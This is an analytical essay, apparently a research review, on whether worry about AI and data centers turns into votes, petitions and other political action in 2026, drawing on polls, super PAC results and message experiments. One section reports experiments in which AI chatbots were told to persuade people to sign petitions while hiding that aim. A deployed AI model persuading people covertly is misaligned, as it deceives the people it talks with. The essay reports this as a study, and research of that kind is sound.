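The towns that voted were not a random sample of the country. In Wilmington, opponents had to collect signatures to get the rezonings onto the ballot, so a town where nobody objected would not have held a vote. But national surveys also found majority opposition to data centers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% of respondents, and 52% of Republicans, opposed data centers in their communities. In Annenberg's polls, opposition rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to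 PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

The link between these votes and AI risk is less clear. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by AI harms and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). In the Massachusetts survey, 28% of people mentioned the environment when they explained their opposition in their own words. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as a proxy for wider arguments about billionaires, inequality and the future. Persily thought that broader anxiety about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, and some of Buchanan's focus group participants apparently wondered whether data centers would be used for surveillance. AI may well have made people more likely to dislike the buildings, but most of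 the reasons people gave would also apply to other industrial plants, such as smelters.

### Whether AI supporters lost because of AI

After the election, Newsweek reported that the lawmakers who had done the most to speed up AI were the most likely to lose. By November 4 it had counted 15 defeated House Republicans, 13 of whom (87%) had booster scores on its scorecard. It also reported that two of five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but gave the share as "60 percent" instead of 40%.

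The 87% means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If that share was also 87%, boosters lost at the same rate as other Republicans. If it was 75%, a group of 15 drawn at random would include 13 or more boosters about a quarter of the time. If it was 60%, that would happen only about 3% of the time, and the result would start to look like evidence that boosters were more likely to lose. Newsweek's article doesn't give the share, but Republicans' average of 3.64 on data centers suggests that a favorable view was common among them.

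Every incumbent in this count was a Republican, in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Garofalo (2026) acknowledges in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party all predicted a Democratic victory. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). A swing that large would have defeated many AI boosters even if AI had not affected any votes.

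The strongest cases for an effect are races where data centers were a central theme. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many of them. But Democrats also flipped the governorships of Iowa and Nevada. Aronoff points to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. As with the governors' races, that result would need to be compared with Democrats' gains in similar places without a data center fight.

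Researchers could answer that by comparing precincts near a proposed data center with precincts that voted similarly in 2022 and 2024 but had no project nearby. If the precincts near the project swung further toward the Democrats, the fight over the data center would be the likely reason. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports little more than the Massachusetts researchers' conclusion that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed." Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

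### What the super PAC results can tell us

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Two rival super PAC networks focused on AI in 2026. Leading the Future, funded by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives a lower total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the light-regulation side and $44.4 million from groups that want safety rules or are hostile to the industry.

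Leading the Future did badly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that it had received no new donations in the last quarter. Its largest spending on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, through two linked super PACs, for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

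Win rate is a poor way to judge a super PAC, since a group can raise it by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' super PACs won all the safe races they entered, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. By the morning after the vote, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). These figures combine the two industries, so they don't isolate the effect of AI money.

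They also come from a year when Republicans in close races were likely to lose. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, where most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the safety side supported. If voters were punishing friends of the AI industry, the safety side's Republicans should have done better. The tally covers few races, and voters may not have known who paid for which ads, but the results fit a swing against Republicans better than a reaction to AI.

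The same doubt applies to the victories that critics of the industry claimed. Gage reports that all eleven candidates targeted by two anti-industry super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. But a group that picks vulnerable Republicans in such a year can expect nearly all of them to lose, whatever its ads are about. If each had a 90% chance of losing anyway, all eleven would lose about 31% of the time.

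A party primary avoids this problem because every candidate is from the same party, so the national swing can't favor one of them. The biggest AI spending fight was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who cared about the subject had no clear reason to prefer either candidate.

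## What AI risk messages do to people's stated willingness to act

Campaigners usually test messages in surveys, and many of these surveys try to find out which message would make people sign a petition, write to a politician or join a group. The headline results tend to rank the harms that AI might cause, with jobs or the environment near the top and human extinction at the bottom. These rankings don't show whether any of the messages made people more willing to act, or whether willingness rose along with worry.

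### Picking the most compelling message

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three organizations ran the project: the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They wrote three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

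The researchers used MaxDiff, a method pollsters also use to rank long lists of issues. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. The average respondent saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract how often people picked it as least compelling from how often they picked it as most compelling. A message picked as most compelling 35% of the time and least compelling 15% of the time scores plus 20. Because people pick one most compelling and one least compelling message in every question, the 18 scores average about zero, however compelling the messages are overall.

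Suppose Carol finds all 18 messages dull and wouldn't sign a petition after reading any of them, while her neighbor would sign after reading any one. Both still have to pick a winner 15 times. If they rank the messages the same way, their answers will be identical.

The MaxDiff test can't produce a treatment effect because everyone in it saw the messages, so there was no control group. Messages about jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last, but the ranking could be the same even if the jobs messages made nobody more willing to act and the extinction messages made many people more willing.

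Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages by how compelling people found them, and they treat the scores as evidence of which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But a story about a child's death can be the most compelling message without suggesting anything to do. Their focus groups also give some reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

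People are not very good at judging which messages will persuade them. *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, covers 151 pairs of messages. For each pair, researchers had asked people which message was more persuasive and had also measured which one changed more minds. The message rated more persuasive changed more minds in 58% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. Some health researchers still defend such ratings, and a gap as wide as the one between jobs and extinction may be more reliable than the typical gap in O'Keefe's pairs. Still, the ranking is weak evidence of which message persuades people more, and even weaker evidence of which one leads them to act.

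The theme scores also depend on how well the researchers wrote three messages. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one message, in which an AI therapist had made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Better messages might have raised the score for extinction too, although that theme ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups.

MaxDiff is popular because it gets a precise ranking from a small sample. If Trippenbach and colleagues had instead split their respondents into a control group and six groups that each read about one theme, each group would have had about 150 people. Differences in willingness of less than about 11 percentage points could then have been due to chance, and most messages have much smaller effects.

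The same researchers used their earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to look for people who might act. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions on AI and the world, then singled out five whose members were more worried about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action. Two of the five, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", also vote at high rates. A campaign with little money might sensibly start with such people. But they were already active before anyone showed them a message, so their activity isn't evidence that worry about AI would make other people active.

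### Willingness after reading about one harm

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, came closer to measuring willingness. Its funding proposal on the grant website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, described a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who worry about AI and the few who take part in advocacy. The group proposed showing people randomly chosen messages about different harms, then recording what they said they would do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign group.

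In a preregistered trial in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The top item on the index scores exactly 100, so the scores have probably been rescaled to make the best performer the maximum. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act to prevent it. Suppose that people rate their willingness to act from 0 to 10, and that those who read about the environment average 4.6 while those who read about extinction average 4.0. If the index puts its zero at 3.9 and its maximum at 4.6, extinction scores 14. It also scores 14 if the averages are 9 and 3 and the index puts its zero at 2 and its maximum at 9. A campaigner could ignore the 0.6-point gap in the first case but not the 6-point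 gap in the second.

The meaning of 14 also depends on what zero stands for. If zero is the willingness of people who read nothing, then the extinction text raised willingness by about a seventh as much as the environmental one. If zero is some other point, the extinction text may have had no effect on willingness, or may even have reduced it.

The proposal planned for eight conditions, which would have put about 430 people in each in a sample of 3,467. With groups of that size, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points between two harms could be due to chance. That is more sensitive than a similar American experiment with 1,063 people would have been, but it still may not be able to distinguish harms in the middle of the ranking.

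If willingness to act followed concern, people should be about equally willing to act on harms that worry them equally. The June 2025 five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues allows a rough check.

| Harm | Share of the public concerned | Willingness score in the British trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI disrupting relationships | 60% | 38 |
| AI disrupting jobs | 57% | 58 |
| Loss of control, or extinction | Around 60% in several polls | 14 |

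Concern is nearly the same in all three rows, while willingness ranges from 14 to 58. The comparison is rough, because the concern figures come from other surveys, most of which covered several countries, and someone may worry about losing control of AI without expecting extinction. The figures also measure concern before people read any message, and a message could raise concern about one harm more than another. But the figures fit the pattern in the political polls, where a worry most people share is a poor guide to what they will do.

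Of the emotions the trial measured, only anger predicted action. This would help explain why a general measure of worry is a poor guide to action, since a worried person may be angry, frightened or just gloomy. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues reported a similar result for American politics in *Election Night's Alright for Fighting* (2011). Anger mobilized people more than anxiety or enthusiasm did, both in a randomized experiment and in national election surveys.

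Campaigners who make people angry about AI may not make them more willing to act. In the British trial, angrier people were more willing to act, but people who often protest may simply anger more easily. Anger can also shift with the news. Anger about children's safety surged in people's open-ended answers during the week when the scandal over the chatbot Grok making fake nude images was at its height. If the trial had run a month earlier or later, the harms might have ranked differently.

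### Fear, hope and small acts

An experiment with about 1,200 Americans compared how perceived risk, policy support and willingness to act respond to the same message, which neither the MaxDiff ranking nor the British index shows. Participants read about existential and catastrophic risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, and the researchers compared their answers with a control group's.

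| Outcome | Fearful message | Hopeful message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Largest rise | Smaller rise |
| Support for regulating AI | Rise | Largest rise |
| Support for a six-month pause in AI development | Clearest rise | Less clear |
| Looking for more information and discussing the risk | Rise | Rise |

This result is the most encouraging in the section for the view that worry and willingness to act go together, because every outcome moved in the direction a campaigner would want. Fear did most to convince people that the risk was high, but hope did most to raise support for regulation, apparently because it also made people more confident that regulation would work. Each of the four groups had at most about 300 people, and two groups of that size have to differ by about 0.16 standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The evidence that both tones work better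 than no message is therefore probably stronger than the evidence that hope works better than fear.

A larger literature also supports combining alarm with advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health. On average, such messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they also told people what they could do, and when people had to act only once. This suggests they would help a petition more than a campaign that needs volunteers every week.

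People can promise to seek information or talk about AI much more easily than they can promise political action. A respondent can tell a researcher that she will read more about AI without deciding what the government should do, giving anyone her name or finding out who represents her. Battiston and colleagues found that their warning about jobs raised demand for government intervention but not willingness to sign a petition.

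These results may differ because the experiments asked about different types of act, but they also differ in other ways. The fear and hope messages were about catastrophe, while the warning was about jobs, and readers may expect to deal with job loss themselves but expect governments to deal with catastrophe. The warning also came from a politician, whom some readers would have distrusted. An experiment that gave the same people one warning, then asked about both reading more and signing a petition, would show how much the type of act matters.

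Some experiments measure non-political willingness, such as willingness to buy a product. In November 2025 the economist Abel Brodeur and two colleagues reported an experiment in which 2,142 Americans read positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The negative message raised support for regulating AI and lowered support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology. The positive message raised support for the subsidies and made people more willing to buy appliances that use AI. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

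These treatment effects suggest that bad news about AI's environmental impact can change policy views as well as attract attention. But wanting an AI-enabled appliance is a consumer preference. Someone who reads that AI uses a lot of electricity might avoid such an appliance and feel they have done their part, as Weber's single action bias would predict. A change in what people intend to buy is therefore weak evidence of whether they would write to Congress.

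### How much a promise is worth

Even if a message makes people more willing to act, fewer of them will act than say they will. Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimated in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (2016) that people carry out their intentions about half the time. For the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' survey, the rate was closer to one in fourteen. Much of the research behind the first figure concerns health, whereas survey respondents may never have thought of signing a petition about AI until the researcher asked.

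Webb and Sheeran's 2006 review of experiments that had raised people's intentions found that the change in intention had less effect on behavior when people had little control over the act, when others might react to it, and when the circumstances encouraged habit. These conditions can all apply to politics. A worried voter may have no AI bill to support, a protester has to think about what her colleagues will say, and many people vote, or don't, out of habit.

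People also exaggerate what they have already done. In *Validation* (2012), Stephen Ansolabehere and Eitan Hersh matched survey answers to official voting records and found that roughly half of those who had not voted in 2008 said they had. The false claims came mostly from people who, like typical voters, were educated, partisan and interested in public affairs. These people are also likely to care about seeming responsible, so they may exaggerate when asked about AI safety too.

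In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (2014), Todd Rogers and Masa Aida compared what 29,403 people said before three elections with whether they then voted. Many who said they would vote didn't, and many who said they wouldn't did. Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own answers did. If the same is true of political action on AI, a campaign would learn more by asking people whether they have signed a petition or written to a politician before than by asking whether they would now.

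An experiment can measure a message's effect correctly even if people exaggerate their willingness to act. If the control group and the people who read the message both overstate it by 20 points, the errors cancel out. But if the message itself makes people exaggerate more, the estimated effect is too high. After reading about a teenager's suicide, a participant may feel that answering "I would do nothing" would make her look heartless, so she states more willingness even though she is no more likely to act.

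In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested whether respondents give the answers they think researchers want. They told some respondents what the researchers expected to find, and offered some of them money for giving the expected answer. The results hardly changed, and the money had no consistent effect, so respondents don't seem to change their answers to help researchers. Wanting to look like a decent person is a different motive, and it may be stronger when the subject is a dead child.

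### Two messages compared

A message that makes more people say they are willing to act can still lead fewer people to act. In an invented example, a campaign tests two messages on 1,000 people each. Message A raises the share who say they would sign a petition by 6 points, and 5% of the people it persuades go on to sign, which adds 3 signatures. Message B raises the share by only 3 points, but 15% of the people it persuades sign, which adds 4 or 5.

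| Message | Extra people willing, per 1,000 | Share of them who sign | Extra signatures, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| B | 30 | 15% | 4.5 |

Message A wins over twice as many people in the survey, but B gets 50% more signatures. For A to match B, 7.5% of the people it won over would have to sign. Message A might be a sad story that makes it hard to say no, and B a description of a particular bill that interests fewer readers but makes clear exactly what to sign.

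Both messages also reach people who were already willing to sign. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people would say yes without any message, and 10% of them, or 40 people, would sign. A third message persuades nobody new but reminds these people of the deadline, and 11% of them sign. It produces four extra signatures, more than A, but has no effect on stated willingness. A campaign that measured only willingness would conclude that it should drop the message. This difference between persuasion and mobilization matters most for an issue like AI, on which so many people already agree.

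Campaigns still test willingness because testing action takes far more people. In the example, 46% of people who read message A would say they were willing to act, compared with 43% of those who read message B. An experiment would need about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. To detect the difference in signatures, 43 per 1,000 against 44.5, it would need about 290,000 in each group. Few campaigns can run an experiment that large, so most choose their messages based on stated willingness.

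Researchers can get around some of this by trying to change follow-through directly. In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (2010), David Nickerson and Todd Rogers report an experiment with 287,228 people before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary. An ordinary phone call encouraging people to vote had no significant effect on turnout, and neither did a call that also asked whether they intended to. A third call asked people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand, and it raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among those reached. Almost all the gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, perhaps because those who lived with other voters had already made plans together.

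## What people actually do: petitions, donations and letters to legislators

To learn whether a message makes people act, researchers have to offer them something to do and record who does it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in experiments with 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026, using AI chatbots that argued for real British petitions. The petitions called for changes such as nuclear disarmament, proportional representation and better treatment of mother pigs. None was about losing jobs to AI or losing control of it, though one, from the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition.

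Participants rated their support for a petition from 1 to 7. About four in five then talked for around seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The others, the control group, chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards everyone rated the petition again and could sign it in a pop-up window in the survey. Anyone who gave up before the final click counted as not signing.

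| What people could do | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Give away part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +£0.08, or 4.9 points of the bonus | Not tested |
| Click a screen up to 100 times, earning the organization 3p a click | +2.3 clicks | Not tested |
| Direct charity money to the petition's organization instead of another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

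The effects on signing are large. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments and found that their own effects matched or exceeded many of those reported, including some from face-to-face canvassing. But they paid participants about £12 an hour, and few people would spend seven minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot without pay.

The gains look smaller for acts that took money or effort, although the units differ. Eight pence is a small donation, even from a bonus of a pound or two. Some of the extra clicks were on a petition about child poverty, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when that petition was excluded.

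### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The chatbots changed both attitudes and behavior, but a conversation's effect on attitudes had little relation to its effect on signing. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of the conversation, made by giving each of five AI models three kinds of instructions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, they compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

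In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least of the eight, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through small commitments toward a pledge raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

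The researchers connect this mismatch to the difference between persuasion and mobilization. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. Suppose Rosa rates a petition 3 out of 7, and a chatbot's facts move her to 4. She still doesn't want to sign. Carol rates it 7 from the start, so her rating can't rise, but the conversation gets her to sign. A chatbot that works well on people like Rosa will change attitudes more, and one that works well on people like Carol will collect more signatures. The researchers checked whether this pattern arose because supporters' ratings had no room to rise, and concluded that it hadn't.

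### How much a correlation near zero can show

Both correlations are imprecise because the first experiment has only fifteen data points and the second only eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Pooling them gives a correlation of about 0.1, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.5. This rules out attitudes as an excellent guide to which message will collect signatures, but they could still be a fair one.

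A correlation is also hard to find when one of the variables barely varies. The eight strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while the best strategy for attitudes had more than ten times the effect of the worst. About 30% of the spread in signing was also due to chance, judging by the researchers' test of whether the strategies differed. Attitudes might predict signatures better for a campaign choosing between messages that differ more than these did.

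The range may be narrow partly because every chatbot was trying to get a signature. If a direct request from a persistent conversation partner produces most of the signatures, the accompanying arguments will make little difference. Newspaper articles and speeches about AI risk often include no request, so the result may not apply to them.

The evidence on facts is firmer. In the first experiment, versions of the conversation that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but learning was not associated with signing petitions (−0.15). The confidence intervals for these correlations don't overlap, and both figures were nearly the same in the second experiment. The 15 versions shared models and instructions, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes, but the gap between the two correlations is wide. Factual instructions still raised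 signing by 12 points in the first experiment, about as much as a mixture of other instructions (13 points).

Other research finds a closer match between attitudes and behavior. Daniel O'Keefe's *The Relative Persuasiveness of Different Message Types Does Not Vary as a Function of the Persuasive Outcome Assessed* (2013) pooled 2,062 effect sizes and found that the kinds of message that did better on attitudes tended to do better on behavior as well. Averaging over many studies cancels much of the chance variation that affects an experiment with eight strategies, but the average is less helpful to a campaigner choosing between two particular messages.

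### What made people act on climate change

Climate campaigners face the problem that AI campaigners describe, a public that is worried but mostly inactive, and researchers have tested far more messages on climate than on AI. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. Academics and campaigners submitted the messages, which took about five minutes each. The control group watched a video on tying knots. All participants then had several chances to act, some involving real actions and others only promises.

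| Outcome in the control group | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moving money out of a bank that funds fossil fuels | Promise | 73% |
| Supporting candidates who would act on climate | Promise | 68% |
| Joining a climate march | Promise | 65% |
| Donating to an environmental organization | Recorded choice | 49% |
| Writing to a representative | Recorded act | 41% |
| Signing a petition | Participant's own report | 19% |

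If 65% of American adults marched, the crowd would number about 170 million, so that figure mostly shows how easily people make promises. The measured actions also need careful interpretation. Participants divided $10 between themselves and the organization, but the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 people, so each choice had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of being carried out. Participants wrote their letters in a box in the survey, and a letter counted if it had at least ten characters and expressed any clear thought about the climate, even a dismissive one. The researchers then forwarded it to the person's representative. Being able to write in the survey probably explains why more people wrote letters than signed an outside group's petition.

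The most effective message overall told people that their actions work and would make them happier. It raised public action, such as sharing a video or promising to march, by 10 points, and political action by 6. An appeal to keep America's landscapes pure and sacred raised donations the most, by 6 points.

The ranking changed when the researchers looked only at letters and donations. A patriotic message, which presented protecting the environment as protecting the American way of life, produced the most letters, raising the share of participants who wrote one from 41% to about 47%. It was not among the top messages on the broader measure of political action, two-thirds of which consisted of a promise and a petition signature that nobody verified. The appeal to purity produced the largest donations, about 70 cents more out of $10. These results fit the finding that different messages affect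 different outcomes, but the effects of the top messages were often too similar to tell apart.

Goldwert and colleagues invited all participants back two weeks later, and about a quarter returned. Among them, the researchers found no remaining difference between the message groups and the control group. With so few people returning, they could have missed a modest lasting effect.

Republicans responded to few of the messages, though the appeal to purity raised their financial action by 7 points. Messages about Americans' guilt for past emissions, or about side benefits such as better health and economic growth, did no better than the knot video for anyone. Campaigners often use the side-benefits argument. The closest equivalent for AI would be the argument that safety rules also make products more reliable.

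All these participants had agreed to take a survey. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion and randomized which messages more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities saw. When the researchers had asked people what sort of climate message would motivate them, people chose gentle, polite ones. On Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do did better, especially with pictures of climate damage such as floods, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Reacting to a post is a much smaller act than turning up to a meeting, but the trial is a good reason to distrust rankings based on asking people which message they find most compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues used that method to produce the main ranking of AI messages.

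### Why willing people do nothing

Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady argued in *Voice and Equality* (1995) that people stay out of politics because they lack the means or the motivation, or because nobody has asked them. Worry about AI affects only motivation, and it may motivate people less than campaigners expect.

The simplest obstacle to acting is lack of means. A person needs time, an internet connection and some idea of whom to write to, and fewer people follow through with each extra step. Goldwert and colleagues showed participants opportunities to act in random order, and take-up fell steadily for those that came later. A worried parent who means to write to Congress has more tasks to get through than those participants did.

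**Free riding.** In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group will often fail to pursue a goal they all share. If the group succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing, and one person's contribution hardly affects whether it succeeds. So each has a reason to leave the work to others. This is the free-rider problem. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put a similar idea into a formula for voting in 1968, which works for letters too. A person gains by writing if

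p × B + D > C

Here B is how much the person values the result, p is the chance that this one letter brings it about, D is any satisfaction from the act itself, and C is the time and trouble the letter takes.

Suppose a law on AI safety would be worth $10,000 to Carol, and her letter raises its chance of passing by one in ten million. Then p × B is a tenth of a cent. Writing the letter takes 15 minutes, which she values at $5, so she doesn't write it. If an article frightens her so badly that the law becomes worth twice as much to her, p × B rises to a fifth of a cent, and she still doesn't write. On this account, worry raises only B, which hardly matters when p is so small.

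The calculation changes if Carol cares about other people. If the law would be worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans and she counts their benefit as fully as her own, B is $34 billion and her letter is worth $3,400. Free riding is therefore a weak explanation for inaction among people who worry about AI on everyone's behalf, as those who fear extinction presumably do. It also predicts too little participation. *Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans had contacted a politician in the past year, while Olson's logic implies that hardly any would.

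If people free ride, they should do less when they learn that others are doing more. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni et al., 2019) tested this with university students in Hong Kong before a 2016 democracy march. A random group of students was told how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. But Page and Ruebeck list studies with mixed results, including some in which people joined in more when they heard that others had. A campaign that publicizes its numbers could therefore encourage supporters to act or make them feel less need to, and the evidence doesn't make it easy to predict which.

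Olson's theory is better at explaining who gets organized. He expected small groups with a lot at stake to organize more easily than large ones. A few hundred households next to a planned data center have their own water and electricity bills to protect, and their signatures may decide the outcome. Protection from an AI catastrophe, by contrast, would benefit everyone on Earth, whether or not they had signed anything.

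**Political efficacy.** In terms of the formula, political efficacy is the belief that p is greater than zero. The formula depends on what people believe p to be. If someone thinks that politicians ignore letters, or that AI companies will do as they like, their p is zero, and no amount of concern for other people makes a letter worth writing.

Telling people that politics works may do little to strengthen their belief that government responds to citizens. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that paid for a great deal of clean energy. Information about the law strengthened this belief by only 0.07 standard deviations and had no effect on climate advocacy. A short fictional film in which activists helped bring the law about strengthened the belief by 0.5 standard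 deviations. The film also raised donations to lobbying organizations by 19% and the number of people seeking information about climate marches by 54%. These are relative increases, so 54% could mean a rise from 2 people in 100 to 3.

The message that did best in the climate megastudy also targeted efficacy beliefs. In Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, participants answered questions about whether sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching do any good. They then read that these actions do help, with the example of the activist group Sunrise Movement's part in passing the Inflation Reduction Act. They also remembered or imagined making friends through climate action. Goldwert and colleagues found signs that stronger efficacy beliefs caused most of the effect, but in follow-up experiments the efficacy and emotional parts worked better together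 than either did alone.

The message praised four kinds of action, and the survey then gave participants chances to do or promise those same four. Some of the message's advantage may also come from this match, and a campaign would have to copy the match to get that benefit.

AI campaigners can't easily use this message because it relies on a past success. Climate groups had a large federal law, while supporters of frontier AI regulation have state laws, such as New York's and California's, but no comparable federal one. The local votes against data centers in November 2026 are the best-known recent case of ordinary people stopping something connected with AI. Among people who hear of them, these votes may increase efficacy more than any warning could.

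Page and Ruebeck tested whether people are more likely to email Congress when another citizen asks them to. They recruited Americans who believed that humans cause climate change, offered them a form for emailing Congress, and showed a random group an invitation from a Democrat who had already sent an email. Among people who leaned Democratic, the invitation raised the share who emailed from about 25% to 31%. Among people who leaned Republican, the share went from about 8% to 10.5%.

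Six points is a sizeable effect for a few lines from a stranger. Being asked may have a larger effect in ordinary life, where people have usually had no request at all. In this experiment, everyone already had the form in front of them, including those who saw no invitation. An invitation from a friend would probably also have more effect than one from a stranger.

Page and Ruebeck also tested whether people are more likely to email Congress when others will hear about it. About 33% of Democrats in the control group sent an email. The share was about 46% when the researchers promised to tell other participants about the email after those participants had decided whether to write their own, and about 49% when they promised to pass it on beforehand as an invitation. So most of the gain came from knowing that others would hear about the email, and only about 3 points came from the chance to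 recruit them. In the formula, being seen to act raises D, and that seems to have moved people more than a better chance of influencing the outcome. A campaign could use this without changing anyone's view of AI, for example by letting people who write to a legislator show their friends that they did.

Democrats were 27% more likely to invite other liberals than to invite conservatives. They expected to have about half as much influence on conservatives as on liberals, and they were roughly right. Support for AI regulation is less partisan than support for climate policy, so AI campaigners might not face the same gap, but they would have to test that.

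### When the message was about AI

Very few researchers have given people a message about AI risk and then recorded whether they signed a petition, donated or wrote to a legislator. In a Manifund funding proposal, Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no research on mobilizing people around AI governance. Two experiments have since come close to filling that gap, but no published experiment seems to report how much a warning of AI catastrophe affected any recorded political action.

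In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, around 3% of participants signed a real petition on AI and jobs. They signed on an outside website, so the researchers could not tell which message each signer had read. The finding that no message raised willingness to sign therefore applies only to what people promised. The petitions people signed also differed from the ones they had promised to sign.

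| Petition | Share of those willing to sign (control group) | Share of those who signed (all groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: protect workers from AI | 38% | 36% |
| Balanced: promote AI and protect workers | 36% | 52% |
| Optimistic: promote AI | 27% | 12% |

About as many people promised to sign the pessimistic petition as the balanced one, but among the roughly 340 people who actually signed, many more chose the balanced one. People who promised to sign the optimistic petition were the least likely to do so. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, although the figures for promises and signatures come from different groups of participants.

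The researchers also calculate that a 3% signing rate would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States. Reaching that number would require every American to take a survey about AI and then see a link to the petition. Real petitions reach a small part of the public, usually people who come across them while doing something else.

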